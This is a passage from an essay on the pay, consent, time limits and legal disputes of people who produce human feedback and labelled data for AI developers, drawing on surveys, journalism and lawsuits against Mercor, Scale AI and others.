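A full experiment looks feasible. *Safe RLHF* did something similar for the wording of the task. It collected separate and combined judgements and trained models on both, though it also changed the training method. For pay, researchers could recruit everyone at one advertised rate and then randomly raise it for some, as Ho and colleagues did with proofreaders. Every group would contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in their labels would come from how they worked. Advertising different rates to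 other randomly chosen people would show how pay changes who applies.

Every group should label the same pairs of answers, including some in which the more confident, longer or more flattering answer is wrong. Accuracy on those pairs would show whether better pay reduces systematic error or only makes people more consistent. The researchers could then train a reward model and a language model on each group's labels. They could ask people from outside the contributor pool to judge the results, and give them plenty of time to check the facts.

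## What contributors, task designers and court cases report

Until someone runs that experiment, the most detailed accounts of how pay affects feedback work come from contributors, task designers and the complaints contributors have taken to court. These accounts can show how a pay rate or a deadline might lead to a bad label and what harm the work might do, but not how often either happens or how much of it is due to pay alone.

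### A survey of American data workers

The median wage of $15 an hour comes from a survey in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America union's branch for workers at Google's parent company. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 people in depth.

Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Someone who earned the median wage for the median number of paid hours would make $22,620 a year.

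Nobody keeps a list of American data workers, so a survey can't sample them at random, and people with money worries may have more reason to answer a union's questions. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 86% would fit a true figure of about 67%, which is still a large majority. "Data worker" is also a broad term, and one person quoted in the study rates search results for Google.

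The CWA study concludes that conditions in the United States are similar to those in poorer countries, although it surveyed only Americans. Unpaid waiting and poor access to mental health care may well be common to both, but the Americans' median wage was many times what the best-known group of Kenyan workers earned.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text describing child abuse, torture, suicide and similar subjects, so that it could train a filter to detect such material. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

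The most junior workers had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of roughly $70 (about 40%) because the material was so explicit. Some bioethicists recommend this kind of danger money. When Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, some of the workers moved to other projects without the bonus and others lost their jobs.

Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, who all said that the job had scarred them mentally. They also said that their targets left little time for counselling, which Sama disputed. OpenAI said that it hadn't set productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Four people's accounts can't show how common such harm is, but they are consistent with other research, which has found burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among people who review or label disturbing content.

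The Sama workers were employees of an outsourcing firm, whereas many contributors now work from home as freelancers and have degrees or professional experience. Developers have also shifted much of their spending to expert answers and grading criteria. But some contributors still handle disturbing material.

### What contributors knew when they agreed

In March 2026, The Verge and New York Magazine published *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), an article based on conversations with more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them for Mercor. Dzieza gave most of them pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The article probably gives too much weight to bad experiences, since contented contributors have little reason to risk their jobs by talking to a journalist. It is still the most detailed account of how well-qualified people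 come to do this work.

One of them, called Katya in the article, had moved from journalism into content marketing but found that AI had automated much of the work. She was unemployed and had to find somewhere to live quickly when Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and the criteria that defined a good answer. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for. The pay was very good and she enjoyed the work.

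A worker's consent can be valid even if she doesn't know who the client is. Temporary office staff often know little about the business their work will serve. Katya knew what she would be doing and how much she would earn. She also knew that she would be training the technology that had taken her job, which was what troubled her most. The client's name would matter more to someone who objects to a particular company or to its military contracts, because she can't act on her objection without knowing who is buying her work.

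The way Mercor made its next offer seems a bigger problem. The company cancelled Katya's first project within days, while she was saving for a deposit on an apartment. It next emailed her at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, telling her to sign the contract and join an introductory call in 45 minutes. She had little time to ask questions, and she had learned from losing the first project not to hesitate. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake.

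Confidentiality agreements also prevent contributors from warning each other. Some contributors are so afraid of breaking these agreements that they invent code names for projects that already have code names. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the secrecy keeps pay down, because people who can't say what they have worked on can't use that experience to ask for more.

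Some contributors may not know what a task involves when they accept it. According to a lawsuit filed against Mercor in December 2025, one man accepted a project and then found he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. If that is true, his acceptance wasn't valid consent to the recordings, whatever the project paid.

### How task designers decide what to disclose

Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, studied disclosure by interviewing 23 people who had designed crowdwork tasks with sensitive content. They found the designers through LinkedIn, publications and referrals, and paid each $30 for an interview of 60 to 90 minutes. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Most had designed tasks involving hate speech, and nine had asked people to provoke models into bad behaviour. The designers mainly used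 Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so their accounts may not apply to companies like Mercor.

The designers had no shared standard for what needed a warning. One assumed crowdworkers were already hardened by what they had seen on the internet, while another went through the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. Some thought an honest description of the task was enough. One mentioned only that there might be "sensitive or controversial material", whereas another warned people that they might feel fear and depression.

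Few of them faced any consequences for getting this wrong. One said their company had guidelines on informing workers but wouldn't discipline anyone for ignoring them. Another worked for a company whose quality department checked every task before launch, which seemed unusual. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Designers disagreed about whether warnings help or harm the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and thought distressed workers were paying less attention. Others worried that a warning would influence the answers. One of them preferred to describe a task as collecting opinions about a computer system, without naming the sensitive subject. Another chose not to limit a task to people who had opted into sensitive work on Prolific, because the researchers wanted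 reactions from people who would find it upsetting.

That last concern is reasonable, because a warning can change who takes part. Suppose 50 of 100 people would label an insult hateful. After reading a warning, 20 people leave, including 16 who would have called it hateful. Of the 80 who remain, 34 call it hateful, so the share falls from 50% to 43%. A filter trained on their labels would flag fewer insults than one trained on labels from all 100 people.

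But leaving out the warning gets more representative labels by using the 20 people who would have refused if warned. A developer could instead ask everyone some mild questions first, see how those who leave differ from those who stay, and give more weight to the people who stay but resemble those who left. This wouldn't remove the error completely, but it would respect people's decisions to leave.

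Designers may also underestimate the harm, because they often learn about it only from comments at the end of a task. One was shocked when a worker wrote that the content had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for comments, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. One designer pointed out that people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so it missed those who may have been most upset. Another designer adapted a survey tool to ask people why they were leaving.

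### Refusing a task

Some designers let workers stop at any time, but those who do may lose their pay. One told Zhang and colleagues that leaving halfway wouldn't count against workers, but that they would lose their payment. If a task pays $6 for half an hour and the worst passage comes after 25 minutes, someone who stops there gets nothing for 25 minutes of work. The longer she works, the more she loses by stopping, which gives her a strong reason to read to the end. The designer could solve this by paying for the time already worked.

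Refusing one task on a platform that supplies regular work can put later income at risk. The man who had to read sexually explicit scripts alleges that Mercor might have deactivated him if he had abandoned the project. If he had no right to further work, this wasn't coercion by Wertheimer and Miller's test. But he has a stronger complaint than someone who knowingly accepts an unpleasant task and then changes his mind, because Mercor would have been penalising him for refusing something he hadn't agreed to do.

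Many of the people in Dzieza's article had few alternatives. Chris had lost regular work on a television show whose makers turned to ChatGPT to draft episodes. Mercor was his only source of income. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, needed the money. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, had lost 85% of her work in a year and could find little in her field except jobs training AI.

Lindsay's account fits the idea of an irresistible offer unusually well. She hates generative AI and thinks it has no place in the creative industries, but she tagged Instagram videos for Meta because she had to pay her rent. "I swallowed my hatred and signed up," she said. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who labelled Urdu and English text for the data company Invisible Technologies also said she took the job to pay her bills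 and kept doing it although she felt uneasy about it.

Neither woman describes being tempted by a large sum. Lindsay worked on the $21-an-hour project that Mercor ended and reopened at $16. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but people there accepted it because they needed the money. One supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that people already on the project could continue. Lower pay did not make people freer to refuse, as in Millum and Garnett's example of the drug study.

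Contributors also seem aware that they may be helping to replace themselves. In the CWA survey, 52% thought they were training AI to do other people's jobs and 36% thought they were training it to do their own. Futurism reported that Katie Williams, a video editor who captioned and rated clips for Mercor, joked with her friends about helping to replace herself.

### Contributors who value the work

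Some people do well from feedback work. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and to a chemist who had also found jobs demonstrating poker and singing. People who joined Mercor when it was recruiting heavily said it paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. The CWA study, which is otherwise very critical, reports that workers value how flexible and accessible the work is.

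These accounts are a reason to be careful about protecting contributors by limiting what companies can offer them. A limit low enough to make the work easy to refuse would take income from the playwright, who doesn't appear to need protection. Even Katya, who was desperate when she applied, had fun with the models on her first project.

Contributors who enjoy the work can still lose it. One, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had steady work for a year writing grading criteria for questions that models couldn't answer. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he tried, and his output fell from three or four sets of criteria a week to one at most. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. He could have consented freely to each task without foreseeing how soon the work would run out.

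### Time limits

Nearly every contributor Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands increased, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. Katya's third project paid her $8 an hour less than the first. She also had to find questions that the model couldn't answer, with no extra time.

The article traces this pattern to how AI developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak in some subject, orders a batch of data and pauses while it tests the result. It then asks for something slightly different that takes longer to produce. The data company has already quoted a price based on the old task, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Contributors can describe how their work changed afterwards, but they can't say how much of the change was due to the lower pay, because the task and the deadline changed as well.

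Limits on paid time can make an hourly wage work like a piece rate. Steve McKinney, a contributor who sued Scale AI, alleged that the company cut people's pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. Suppose a contributor earns $30 an hour, but the platform pays for no more than 30 minutes on each task. She gets $15 whether she spends 30 minutes or 45, so an extra 15 minutes of checking is unpaid. A strict limit could remove much of the advantage of paying by the hour.

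In the CWA survey, more than half of the respondents whose tasks came with a time estimate said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they had too little training. A bonus wouldn't fix the lack of training, and neither would more time unless people could use it to learn.

A retail expert working for Mercor had to write requests that an AI model would fail on. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She responded by switching off the monitoring software and asking Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write the requests, then asked another chatbot to make them sound more human. The buyer was paying for an expert's knowledge of where models fail, but some of what it received was guesses generated by models.

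Chris also switched off the software, but he did so to work for free. He read the instructions and finished difficult tasks off the clock because he had seen people disappear from the project after admitting that they had gone over the time limit. His data may have been excellent, but he lost pay, and the company's records understated how long the tasks took. If a task takes four hours and contributors report three, the manager who sets the next limit will think that three hours is enough.

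The monitoring software didn't prevent either of these things, though data companies say they need it to record hours and stop people from using AI. It could deduct time it classed as unproductive, and it prompted Chris to confirm he was working if he didn't type for a few minutes. Such software can't easily distinguish a contributor who has stopped to think about which of two answers is better from one who has left her desk.

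People on Katya's second project were paid by the hour but still hurried. When managers announced that tasks were coming, everyone tried to finish as many as they could before they ran out. On Mimi's project, tasks might arrive at seven in the evening, and people exchanged tips on staying awake. Tiredness could add random errors to their labels, or systematic ones if it makes everyone trust the more confident answer.

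### Unclear scoring and sudden removal

The theoretical contracts that reward careful labelling assume that contributors know what earns the bonus. Mercor's contributors complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. Chris said that when his colleagues asked for guidance, they might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". They could lose their place if they judged wrongly.

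Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often removes contributors without telling them. They log in and find no tasks, which happens so often that they call it "the dash of death". One man who lost his work this way had been teaching voice models to answer with the right amount of feeling. He wondered whether he had worked too many hours or the quality of his work had slipped, and had no way to find out.

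A contributor who is removed without explanation can't learn from it what she did wrong. Like the fear of rejection on Mechanical Turk, her removal may make other contributors more careful, but it may also lead them to submit whatever they think the reviewer would choose.

Dzieza's interviews make this plausible, but nobody compared the contributors' labels before and after they began to fear removal. Katya suspected that Mercor was using the $16 project to test how little it could pay without damaging the data. A company with the labels from both the $21 and $16 projects could at least check whether quality fell, though the people who accepted the lower rate may have differed from those who left.

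Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the work is project-based by nature, and that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her reply answers some of the complaints about insecurity, but not those about shrinking time limits or confusing instructions.

### Lawsuits over pay and employment status

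McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale promised people $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay. If so, people accepted the work on false information about their earnings, which undermines their consent more clearly than the size of the offer does.

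His main claim was that Scale had wrongly treated its contributors as independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how she works, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business. The second would be hard for a company like Scale to prove, since supplying labelled data is its business.

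Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved it, and a non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no report of final approval. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, sees the payment as a sign of how hard California's test is for such companies. That may be right, but the case settled before any court decided whether the contributors were employees.

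The test could also affect data quality. Close supervision may improve labels, but it is also evidence that a company controls its workers. A company that wants to keep calling them contractors therefore has a reason to give them less guidance, even if their labels get worse.

In May 2025 Chloe Agape, a former Scale worker, sued the company and the staffing firm HireArt over her wages. She started as a contractor, then became an hourly and later a salaried employee, and says she did similar work throughout. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale the day she sued. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents other contributors, alleges that Scale required unpaid training and was more likely to dismiss people who complained. These are one side's claims, made on a page that also seeks new clients.

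By March 2026, contributors had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months and a similar case against Surge. All four suits accused the companies of treating employees as contractors while exerting "extraordinary control" over their work.

### Lawsuits and complaints about harm and surveillance

Soon after McKinney sued, a group of contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for this work, brought a separate case over psychological harm. They said the platform had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. Scale told TechCrunch in January 2025 that it warns people about sensitive work, lets them opt out at any time and gives them access to wellness programmes.

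Both sides may be describing the platform accurately. A contributor can have a button that lets her skip a task and still be afraid to use it if she doesn't know whether skipping will reduce her future work. To settle the matter, a court or researcher would need Scale's records on people who opted out, including how many tasks they received over the next few weeks compared with similar people who continued. The McKinney settlement resolved claims about wages and hours, so it left this question open.

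In Europe, the dispute is about monitoring. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints allege tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers worked on Outlier. The complaints also challenge the platform's identity checks, which use biometric data such as a person's face.

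Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had found no wrongdoing by the company, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

Scale's reply raises the question of consent again, this time to the use of personal data. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, though a company can sometimes rely on another legal ground. A contributor has a real choice about the advertising trackers if she can turn them off and keep working. If she would have to give up the job to refuse them, her agreement shows that she wanted the work but is weak evidence that she accepts the tracking.
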